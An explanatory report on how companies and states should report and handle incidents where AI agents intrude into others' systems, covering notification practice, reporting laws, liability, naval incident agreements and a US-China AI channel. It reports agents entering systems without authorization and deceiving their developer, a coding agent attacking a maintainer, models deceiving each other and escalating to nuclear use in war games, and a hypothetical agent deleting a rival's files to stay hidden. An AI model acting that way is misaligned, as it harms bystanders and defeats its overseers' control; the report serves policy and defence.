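> On October 6, between 02:10 and 05:40 UTC, an AI agent that we run logged in to your order database without our authorization. It used the account "svc-report" from the network address 203.0.113.24. Our run number is 48213. We stopped the agent at 06:15 and have saved its records. Please disable that account, keep your logs from October 5 onward, and call the security number on our website. We do not yet know whether the agent copied data or whether other agents used the same account. We will write again by 18:00 UTC today.

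The identifiers are the most useful part, because the receiver can check them against its own logs within minutes. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, learned they were investigating the same intrusion only after exchanging details of stolen credentials.

The message doesn't call the intrusion an accident because the receiver couldn't check that on the first day, and the sender might have to withdraw the claim later, as Anthropic did with part of its first account. Listing the unknowns keeps the receiver from assuming that no data is missing.

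An email from a stranger about a break-in looks like fraud, so the receiver should look up the sender's phone number independently instead of using one in the email. The sender should leave passwords and copied data out of the message, since an intruder may be reading the receiver's mail.

When the affected company writes first, it often has only a clue about whose agent was involved. Without accusing anyone, it can send the times and addresses, ask "Is this yours?" and set a deadline for a reply.

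### How security tests handle "Is this yours?"

European banks have a procedure for answering this question when hired testers attack their live systems. The procedure is part of TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank publishes. The bank's defenders may take the testers for criminals, because only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, according to the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks.

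The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the control team as small as possible but including people with enough authority to make critical decisions. Its leader needs direct access to senior management and a substitute who is available at all times. The team also has to arrange to hear what the defenders are doing, since its members usually aren't defenders themselves.

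Suppose a defender notices an intruder at 2 a.m. and wants to shut down the payment servers:

1. Alert: The defender asks a manager for permission, and the control team hears about it.
2. Check: The control team asks the testers whether the activity is theirs. The testers log everything they do, so they can compare times and accounts.
3. If it is theirs: The control team normally lets the defenders continue, because their response is part of the test. But shutting down critical servers would hurt the bank, so the team's leader pauses the test and stops the shutdown, revealing as little as possible. The leader would also step in if someone were about to call the police.
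4. If it is not theirs: The bank may have a real intruder. The leader can suspend the test while the defenders deal with the attack.

A company that tests AI agents' hacking skills could give a similar role to its emergency contact staff, with a list of all current and past test runs and permission to answer outsiders. Unlike a bank in a TIBER-EU test, an outside company that an agent attacks by mistake has not agreed to the attack. The staff would therefore have no reason to keep the test secret from that company, and they should stop the agent immediately.

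The affected company should also be careful about a reply confirming that the agent was the deployer's, because a criminal could gain time by claiming that an intrusion was only a test. Besides calling back on a published number, the company can ask for a detail it has held back, such as the name of a file the intruder created. A correct answer helps confirm that the deployer has found the right run. A denial is weaker evidence, since the deployer's search may have missed something.

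### The SAFE proposal

AI companies have no common rules for reporting incidents like these. On August 4, 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group formed a week earlier, proposed rules called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

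Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report. An event counts if an AI system gets into another organization's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report some near misses and would keep the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials as evidence. The deadlines are:

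- As soon as possible: Tell the affected organizations. Customers should hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, Cybersecurity Dive reports.
- Four business days: Send SAFE a confidential first report.
- 30 days: Publish a preliminary factual report, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevent it.
- 90 days: Report on the repairs.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." An operator would have to report an intrusion even if its agent believed the target was simulated, which covers the case of Claude Mythos 5 and its malicious package. This is sensible because intent is hard to establish in the first days.

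The deadlines also look realistic. Anthropic published its July findings four business days after identifying the incidents, and by then SAFE would have required only a confidential report.

SAFE's main weakness is that it offers no formal legal protection to companies that report. Its model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential program run by NASA, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, a commentary on a company's website, attributes the success of the aviation program to three features that SAFE lacks. NASA holds the reports, removes the names, and people who report get immunity from enforcement. (The immunity has limits. It doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.)

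An Nvidia executive also compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder, but flight recorders go to accident investigators, who have legal powers to collect evidence. SAFE would ask volunteers for a similarly detailed record without those powers and with no way to protect them from lawsuits.

The Open Secure AI Alliance had more than 120 members when it published the SAFE draft, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, so SAFE would not have applied to the developers behind most of the summer's known intrusions. In September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and there is no sign that it has taken effect since.

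### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days after discovering the incident, but only 24 hours if it puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt (law firm McGuireWoods, 2025). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

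The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or loss of control of the model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

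Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face intrusion may not have met this definition. It injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could apply. The agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and the test was not designed to provoke deception, but it would be hard to show that the intrusion had raised the risk of catastrophe. Laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer would need to investigate before knowing whether it had to report, although the purpose of a report is to start that investigation.

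The EU AI Act's reporting rules cover "serious incidents", meaning deaths or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that copies a competitor's customer list might not cause any of these. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due within five days.

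| | SAFE draft | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Members | Developers of the most powerful models | Makers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| What counts | Unauthorized access, even without damage | Mostly deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage | Mostly serious harm that has already happened |
| First report | 4 business days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Up to 15 days for high-risk systems, sooner in the worst cases |
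| Who receives it | SAFE | California's emergency office | A national authority or the EU's AI Office |

Neither law requires the developer to tell the company whose systems its agent entered. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a report under SB 53 must state only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027, California will publish anonymous yearly summaries, but these will come too late for a company that needs to replace its passwords. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require the deployer or the affected company to notify people.

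### Ten incidents and the warnings that laws miss

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines how well reporting rules would work on real incidents by applying its own eight criteria to ten cases. The criteria form a series of gates. The first two check whether AI was a cause and whether the case is within scope. The third sends some dangers, including stolen model weights and a developer's loss of control, straight to the highest level without proof of harm. The other five cover a shared cause with earlier incidents, severe harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

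Five cases reached the highest level, "escalate," which means that countries should coordinate their response. Two reached "alert," and the criteria discarded three.

Both alerts involved agents. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Little harm resulted, but a criminal with the same access could have done much more, so the case met the near-miss criterion. In the other, a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and nobody could identify its operator.

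A rule that requires reporting only after harm is confirmed would probably miss the Moltbook case. Gomez and colleagues find this kind of rule in both SB 53 and the EU AI Act. They explain that the developer sees the dangerous event, but its consequences happen in other people's systems, where those harmed can't see the cause. If both wait for the rest of the evidence, nobody reports the incident. Global health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

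Small incidents can also add up. EU rules require banks to count computer failures with the same cause together, but SB 53 has no such provision. The test intrusions at Anthropic and Meta, for example, had a common cause, but anyone reading only one company's report would have seen what looked like an isolated mistake.

Ten cases are too few to measure how often a rule fails, and other people might have classified some of them differently. The researchers also judged the cases by their own criteria rather than by the two laws. But the point about confirmed harm depends mainly on the wording of the laws, which anyone can check.

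Earlier triggers would produce more reports, many of them about nothing serious. Arnold and Llerena suggest limiting the extra work by asking for a simple notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the incident. The full report should cover things SB 53 leaves out, such as how long detection took and whether there were earlier warnings.

### Why rivals hesitate

A company's lawyers may want to delay even a short message, because the other side could use it in court. US federal evidence rules reduce this risk a little. A victim generally can't use a company's later repairs to prove negligence, or its settlement offer to prove that it owes money. But the rules usually don't protect a plain factual statement like the one in the sample message. Waiting is also risky, because the damage may grow and a court may later see the delay as further carelessness.

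The companies' security staff can usually exchange technical details of the incident, such as times, addresses and fingerprints of stolen credentials, without breaking competition law. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. But competitors may not agree on prices, and exchanging price plans can also be illegal. If the agents' logs contain bids or customer prices, the companies should remove them or send the logs to an outside investigator.

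Publicity is a harder problem, because a company that reports its own agent's intrusion may end up in the news while a competitor that keeps quiet looks safer. Confidential reporting helps. Requiring every company to report also helps, because a report then no longer makes one company look unusually careless.

Some people who want to report an incident don't know where to send the report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that outside researchers who discover flaws in AI systems often tell only one of several affected developers, or keep quiet because they lack legal protection. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced a system that sends one report to every organization that needs it. This would be useful when three companies each hold evidence of an intrusion, but only a few organizations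 had agreed to receive the system's reports when it launched in July.

### Undoing the damage

The deployer usually has the best list of what its agent changed, but the affected company should make the repairs. If the deployer sends an agent back in to clean up, that is a second unauthorized entry into the system.

It is often better to reverse a few changes individually than to restore a backup. Suppose an agent altered 200 prices in a shop's database at 2 p.m., and customers placed 50 orders before anyone noticed at 4 p.m. Restoring a backup from 1 p.m. would correct the prices but erase the orders. Instead, the agent's deployer can send the shop a list of the 200 changes with the old and new values. The shop can then reverse each change, unless somebody has changed that price again since.

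The clean-up after a TIBER-EU test is a good model for the rest of the work. The testers and the bank change or delete compromised credentials, remove hidden ways back in and shut down the channels the testers used to control their tools. They also plan for backups made during the test, which may contain those tools. A company that restores such a backup six months later could reinstall an intruder's program. The companies should copy the evidence before they start cleaning up.

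The affected company will want the deployer to delete any data the agent copied, but the deployer's transcripts may contain the same data, and both sides need the transcripts as evidence. The companies could give one sealed copy of the transcripts to an outside lawyer and delete the others. The deployer also has to check that the data hasn't entered the training material for its next model, since removing it after training is very difficult.

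### Whether a bargain between agents binds their deployers

Sometimes the damage is an unwanted contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every U.S. state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did, so a company generally can't escape a deal just because its agent made it. A secret spending limit probably won't help either if the seller had no way to know about it. It is safer to put the limit in the signed mandate that the seller sees.

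A company may still be able to cancel a deal because of a mistake. US courts often allow this when the mistake is basic, the company had not accepted the risk of it, and the other side had reason to know about it. It is unclear what this last condition means when a program made the deal for the other side.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether a cryptocurrency exchange could reverse trades that programs had made at an abnormal price. After a fault on the exchange, Quoine, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The majority held that the programs only did what people had written them to do, so it looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. The programmer had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, so the contracts stood, and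 Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing the trades. One judge dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

The majority's approach fits AI agents poorly. Nobody writes an agent's decisions in advance, and its log may contain a sentence such as "This price looks like an error, so accept quickly." A court could reasonably treat that as the company's own knowledge, but the law on this is unsettled.

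### Who pays

If the two companies have a contract, it will usually determine who pays for what, and it often caps the amount. In an unintended encounter, however, they may not have one. The deployer may also have a contract with the company that made the model, but such contracts commonly limit what that company owes.

The affected company can then sue for negligence. It has to show that the deployer owed it a duty of reasonable care, and that the deployer's failure to take that care caused it a loss. If the deployer ignored alerts, or ran a test without a list of permitted systems, that would be strong evidence of carelessness. The deployer can't expect to avoid liability by blaming the agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a customer, and ordered the airline to compensate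 the customer.

Under negligence law, courts in the United States and England often refuse to compensate a purely financial loss when the parties are strangers, so a company that spends $50,000 on investigators might get nothing back. Many courts also reduce the payment if the victim was careless. If the loss is $100,000 and the victim was 30 percent at fault because it had left a password on a public page, the deployer pays $70,000.

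The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects even if they were not careless. But only individuals can claim, for injuries, damaged property and lost data, and the directive excludes property and data used only for work. If an agent deletes a company's order database, the company therefore has to rely on contracts and national negligence law. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

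### Example: two purchasing agents and a $1 million order for fans

Suppose two manufacturers, A and B, both use purchasing agents, and B's agent may also sell spare parts. A's agent needs 200 cooling fans, which normally cost about $50 each. B's agent offers them at the normal price, $5,000 per pack of 100. A's agent misreads this as $5,000 per fan and orders 200 for $1 million. The order is above B's minimum price, so B's agent accepts. A's agent pays a 10 percent deposit of $100,000, and B's warehouse sends the fans overnight for $600.

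A's accountant notices the next morning. A stops its agent and calls B with the order number, the time, both prices and the amount paid. It asks B to hold the deposit and save its own agent's records, and says it doesn't yet know how the error happened. The two companies compare their logs and soon find the confusion about packs.

The simplest settlement is for A to keep the fans at the normal price. A owes $10,000 for them and $600 for shipping, so B refunds $89,400. Returning the fans would add a second shipping bill and leave A without the parts it needs.

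B might refuse and demand the full $1 million. Its agent had offered the fans at $50 each, so B arguably had reason to know that the order was a mistake. A US court might well let A cancel for that reason. But a court that followed the *Quoine* majority would ask what the people who set up B's agent knew. They probably never imagined such an order, so B could win.

Even a weak claim is worth money because the outcome is uncertain. Suppose B sues A for $990,000, the difference between the agreed price and the normal one. A has an 80 percent chance of winning, and each side would spend $150,000 on lawyers. On average, B would gain $48,000 (20 percent of $990,000, minus its legal costs) and A would lose $348,000. A might therefore pay B a large sum to drop a claim that would probably fail.

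Good records change this calculation. If B's log shows that its agent had noticed the error, A's chance of winning might rise to 95 percent. B's claim would then be worth $49,500 before legal costs, so suing would no longer make sense.

The companies could have avoided the dispute by agreeing beforehand, in one sentence, that a price more than 25 percent above or below the current market price would bind neither of them until a person at each company had confirmed it. B's warehouse would then have held the fans until someone at A had looked at the order.

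## When the agents belong to rival states

A company that loses money to another company's agent can sue, but no court could force a rival state to pay. The harmed state may also suspect from the start that its rival sent the agent on purpose. Navies and air forces have faced a similar problem for decades, because their ships and aircraft meet far from home, often when neither government planned it.

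### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other. Captains steered across the other side's path, crews aimed guns at passing ships, and pilots flew low over decks. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan.

The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It doesn't limit how many ships either navy may have or where they may sail, which made it easier to accept than a disarmament treaty. It has four main parts:

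- Forbidden maneuvers: Ships may not aim weapons at a passing ship of the other side, launch objects toward it or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots may not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
- Standard signals: Ships in sight of each other announce their intentions with internationally recognized flags, sounds and lights. Each side also gives warning, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger others.
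- Direct contact: After an incident, each navy gives its account to the other side's naval attaché, an officer at the embassy in its own capital.
- Yearly review: Delegations from both sides meet every year to discuss how the agreement is working.

Suppose a Soviet ship follows an American aircraft carrier to watch it. The agreement allows this, but the Soviet captain has to stay far enough away to avoid a collision and keep clear while planes are landing. If the Soviet crew breaks the agreement by aiming a gun at the carrier, the US Navy sends the details to the Soviet attaché in Washington. If the two sides still disagree, their officers can go through the evidence at the next review, months later, when tempers have cooled.

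The agreement requires captains to stay "well clear" of each other's ships, but it sets no minimum distance and relies on their seamanship. Experienced officers can follow such a rule, but a program would need a more exact one.

The agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them, according to *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. For this finding, CNAS relies on a 1985 study by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones.

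Other things changed at the same time. The superpowers signed their first major nuclear arms agreements in the same week, and the Soviet navy was gaining experience far from its own coast. There was also no similar pair of rival navies without an agreement to compare these two with. But Lynn-Jones still called the agreement "a quiet success" in a study published after relations had worsened sharply, so friendlier politics can't be the whole explanation.

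The agreement did not stop captains who had orders to make contact. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. The Americans were sailing through waters that the Soviet Union claimed, to assert a right to be there. Better signals would not have prevented the collisions, because each side understood what the other was doing.

### Later arrangements and unanswered calls

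Other rivals have copied parts of the 1972 agreement, but usually not all of it.

| Arrangement | Rules of conduct | How the sides talk | Regular contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet agreement, 1972 | Binding | Ships' signals, naval attachés | Yearly review |
| US-China maritime talks, 1998 | None | Meetings of officers | Yearly, with interruptions |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Voluntary | Standard signals and radio phrases | Symposium every two years |
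| US-Russian line over Syria, 2015 | Safety rules for aircrews | Telephone between headquarters | Routine calls |

The US-China talks on safety at sea began in 1998. The two countries added rules of behavior in a 2014 memorandum, which draws on the multinational code from the same year. CNAS notes that Chinese warships have still come dangerously close to American ships several times since then.

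China has also broken off contact when relations were bad. It suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them in April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defense secretary's request to speak to its defense minister. CNAS explains that China seems to treat military contact as a reward for less hostile behavior, while American officials consider it most useful when relations are at their worst.

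The US-Russian hotline for Syria shows that a call can fail even when someone answers. On September 17, 2016, aircraft of the American-led coalition bombed Syrian government soldiers after mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called to stop the attack, but his usual American contact was not there, and he waited for him instead of giving the message to someone else. The coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes during this 27-minute delay, according to the US military's investigation. The coalition had also given Russia the wrong location before the attack.

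Someone on the line can also give false information. In February 2018, a force that included Russian mercenaries attacked an American outpost in eastern Syria. American officers contacted their Russian counterparts, who assured them that the attackers were not Russian. The Americans then bombed the force and killed many of its members. The line may still have kept the two armies out of a direct fight, because by denying that the attackers were Russian, Russia had given up any claim to be defending its own troops.

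### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

In the January 2021 CNAS report *AI and International Stability*, the defense researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on how their autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave near each other and what to do after an accident.

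On March 14, 2023, Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and flew in front of it. One of them then hit the drone, which crashed into the sea. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, writes that the pilots' actions would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement defines military aircraft as "manned," so a pilot could harass a drone without violating it.

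Closing this gap might not have saved the drone. CNAS doubts that any confidence-building measure would have, because a state can choose to break an agreement. But a rule would have made the Russian pilots' conduct a clear violation that American officers could raise at the next review.

The US-China memorandum has similar gaps. Shugart, a retired submarine officer, points out that it tells crews not to shine lasers at people but does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control signals. It also appears to exclude uncrewed warships. The two countries had a dispute over an uncrewed vessel in December 2016, when a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea. China returned it five days later.

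CNAS recommends that the United States start with a unilateral declaration, preferably joined by allies, that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed systems. It would then propose small changes to its agreements with China. More ambitious rules would follow, including radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed craft, a ban on blinding their sensors and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on them. Shugart also wants a way for a state to announce that one of its craft has "gone rogue" and is out of its control.

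Such an announcement would be useful for software agents too. A state could tell a rival that an agent inside the rival's network was its own, that it had lost control of the agent, and that the rival was free to block it. The admission would be embarrassing, and the rival might not believe it. But the rival would have less reason to assume that a government had ordered the agent's next action.

Most of the other rules are harder to transfer, because CNAS advises states to agree only on things they can verify. Another ship's crew can see a drone's position, speed, lights and weapons, but usually can't see whether it is autonomous, who controls it or what it has been told to do in an emergency. A software agent has no lights or hull, and its network address may belong to a bystander. States would therefore have to base rules for agents on effects the other side can check, such as a change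 to a power station's settings.

CNAS also tested its proposals in a tabletop exercise, in which participants act out a crisis under set rules. Shugart reports that such exercises suggest the measures may not work in a full-blown crisis. Governments may abandon the measures because, in such a crisis, uncrewed craft are especially useful for applying pressure without killing anyone.

Shugart thinks this could even make a crisis safer. In June 2019, for example, Iran shot down an American drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. A government should care even less about losing a software agent, since it can start another copy within minutes. But a government that can replace an agent so easily also has one less reason to be cautious about sending it into a rival's network.

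### Simulated crises between language models

In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, language models played the governments of eight nations. Over 14 simulated days, each model chose from 27 actions, ranging from waiting to a full nuclear attack. The most severe and unpredictable escalation came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The models tested are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

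Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran a more recent test for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model announced its intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. The models often tried to deceive each other, and a threat was more likely to make the opponent escalate than back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

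These results don't predict what a real government would do, since people make decisions about nuclear weapons and the models may have treated the crisis as a game. Even these three models are now well behind the best. The effect of the deadline is the most useful finding for agent designers, because it suggests that a model can look safe in one test and behave very differently after a small change in the rules. A military that tests an agent only in open-ended exercises could miss that difference.

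The games are also relevant to how rivals should communicate. If announcements and actions often differ, an agent should check whether a rival agent has stopped rather than rely on its promise to stop. A person should handle any message that could be a threat.

### When an attacking agent meets a defending agent

Computer networks are the most likely place for the agents of rival states to meet, because states already spy on each other there. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing most of the work. Defenders use AI too. No case is publicly known in which two states' agents escalated against each other, but it could happen like this:

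1. Entry: State A's agent breaks into a power company in state B. Its orders are to copy documents and stay hidden.
2. Trace: B's defending agent notices, follows the connection to a server abroad and breaks into that server to find out what the intruder took.
3. Clean-up: A's agent detects an intruder on its server. To stay hidden, it deletes its files from the power company's machines, along with one file that the control software needs.
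4. Retaliation: Part of the grid fails. B's agent classifies this as sabotage and disables the foreign server, which belongs to a hospital in a third country.

Neither government ordered sabotage, but B now has a blackout and A has seen B attack a hospital. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the underlying problem the cybersecurity dilemma. A state may enter a rival's network only to learn about threats, but it could use the same access to prepare an attack, so a rival that discovers the intrusion has good reason to fear one. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, warns that the great powers' deep mistrust would make it easy to misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation.

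The agents' speed makes this worse. If each agent takes two minutes to respond and officials need 30 minutes to reach each other, the agents will have made 15 moves before the officials first talk. The call over Syria took about that long to get through, even though the two militaries already had a working line.

Either state could stop this particular sequence on its own. B could let its agent block intruders and save evidence on B's own network but require a person's approval before the agent enters a machine abroad. The sequence would then stop at step 2. A could forbid its agent to change or delete anything it did not create, and enforce the rule in software. A's spy agency may object that this leaves traces, but a few leftover files would attract far less attention than a blackout.

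In 2014, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked US intelligence documents, told *Wired* that the National Security Agency was developing a system called MonsterMind that could automatically retaliate against the source of a cyberattack. He objected that it could hit innocent countries, because attackers often route their traffic through them. Accidental attacks carry the same risk to bystanders, as when agents attacked Hugging Face from a bystander's machine in 2026.

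### The US-China AI incident channel

In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up an incident channel for AI. The two governments had held an official AI dialogue in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The first round took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

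US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan a few days before the visit. The Chinese-language newspaper report *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (星島日報, 2026) mentions an emergency line and an effort to reach a common understanding of major risks, such as out-of-control agents.

The very short official American announcement after the visit says that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents," using the Trump administration's term for AI. The Chinese announcement is just as brief and nearly the same, but uses "AI." ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two militaries also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter if an agent belonged to an armed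 force, but the governments have not explained how it would work with the AI incident channel.

The announcements leave out nearly everything an official would need to know to use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Neither has published a deadline for answering a warning or a list of the incidents that require one.

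Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese university's computers. The company might discover the break-in first and have no legal duty to tell the US government. If it did report the break-in, the report might go to a state emergency office that has no link to Beijing. Meanwhile, the university might report an American attack to Chinese officials, who would have to decide whether to ask Washington or respond in kind. The channel can help only if the right people in both governments hear about the incident in time.

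### Proposals for making the channel work

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that China and the United States first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It suggests they then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what follows if one side fails to report. According to the article, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said time had been short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November.

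*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Military practice supports this. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline send test messages every hour, so they know the equipment works and are used to answering messages.

The next table shows one way to fill the gaps, adapted from features of the naval agreement and lessons from the Syrian line. The times in it are only starting points.

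| Open question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers a message? | An agent from one country is inside the other's critical systems, or a developer has lost control of a model that can reach the internet |
| Who operates the channel? | Duty officers at each country's cyber agency, at all hours, with direct contacts at the main AI companies |
| How fast is the response? | Automatic receipt within one minute, a person's reply within 15 minutes, first facts within four hours |
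| What does a message contain? | Times, network addresses, file fingerprints, what the sender has stopped and what it wants the other side to do |
| How do they practice? | Daily test messages, two surprise drills a year and a yearly review of all incidents |

Any duty officer should be able to accept a message. If the Russian caller in 2016 had given his warning to the first American who answered, the coalition could have stopped bombing up to 27 minutes earlier. A fixed form in both languages would make this easier and reduce translation errors.

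As in the SAFE draft for companies, the trigger should not depend on intent. It should also be narrow at first, because states scan each other's networks constantly, and duty officers who received hundreds of alerts a day would soon ignore them.

Sharing network addresses and file fingerprints can also reveal how a country detects intruders. The two sides could therefore allow a first message that describes only the affected system and the time. The receiver could often find its own agent from these details, and the sender would keep its detection methods secret.

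An incident channel can't replace precautions, because it is useful only after something has gone wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column for the Chinese business news site 财新网, Gilad Abiri says the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Those requirements would be harder to agree on than an incident channel. Trump told other leaders at the November summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

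### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether the two governments held the next round of talks on time. In their announcements, the United States promised an exchange "by November 2026" and China promised one "in November." On November 10, Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

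Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. However, the article does not describe the guardrails, and the site mainly collects other outlets' news. Five days after the meeting, Abiri's column still described the next dialogue as planned for November.

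As of December 5, no separate exchange between officials has been publicly reported. They may have met privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange. There is also no public sign that the incident channel is working. The presidents could next discuss it at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects them to meet again there.

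### Ignored calls, false messages and greater risks

Critics of the channel can point to a long record of unanswered calls. China declined the American call about the balloon, and it could do the same after an AI incident, especially if it thought silence would put pressure on Washington. A channel that one side ignores may even be harmful if the other side has made plans that depend on it. An official might wait two hours for an answer from Beijing while an agent spreads through a power company's network, or interpret the silence as proof of an attack.

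States can reduce this danger if their first response never depends on an answer. The defender immediately blocks the agent and disconnects the affected machines, then sends its message. An automatic receipt would at least show that the message arrived. Routine contact between technical staff may survive a political dispute better than a call between ministers, but the evidence is mixed. The US and Soviet navies kept working together under their agreement through some very tense years, but China suspended the maritime talks, which were also routine.

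A government could also lie over the channel. It might call a deliberate intrusion an accident to gain a few hours and finish copying the files, or report an invented incident to see how the other side reacts. The false assurance over Syria in 2018 shows that officers do pass on untrue statements, knowingly or not.

But a government that receives a message doesn't have to believe it or stop defending its networks. If China says that an agent is out of control and will stop at 14:00, American defenders can keep blocking it and see whether it stops. A specific claim like this is riskier for a liar than a general denial, because the other side can soon check it. A government that lies about one incident will also find it harder to convince others that the next one is an accident, even if it is one and it matters that they believe it.

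The channel might also encourage governments to take more risks. Shugart observes that China tries to discourage American military operations near its coast by making them seem dangerous. On that view, a reliable emergency line helps the side that sails close to the other's shores. Governments might similarly send more agents into each other's networks if they thought a phone call could settle any trouble. This happened on the shared server in the earlier example, where both companies' agents fought more often once fights had less serious consequences.

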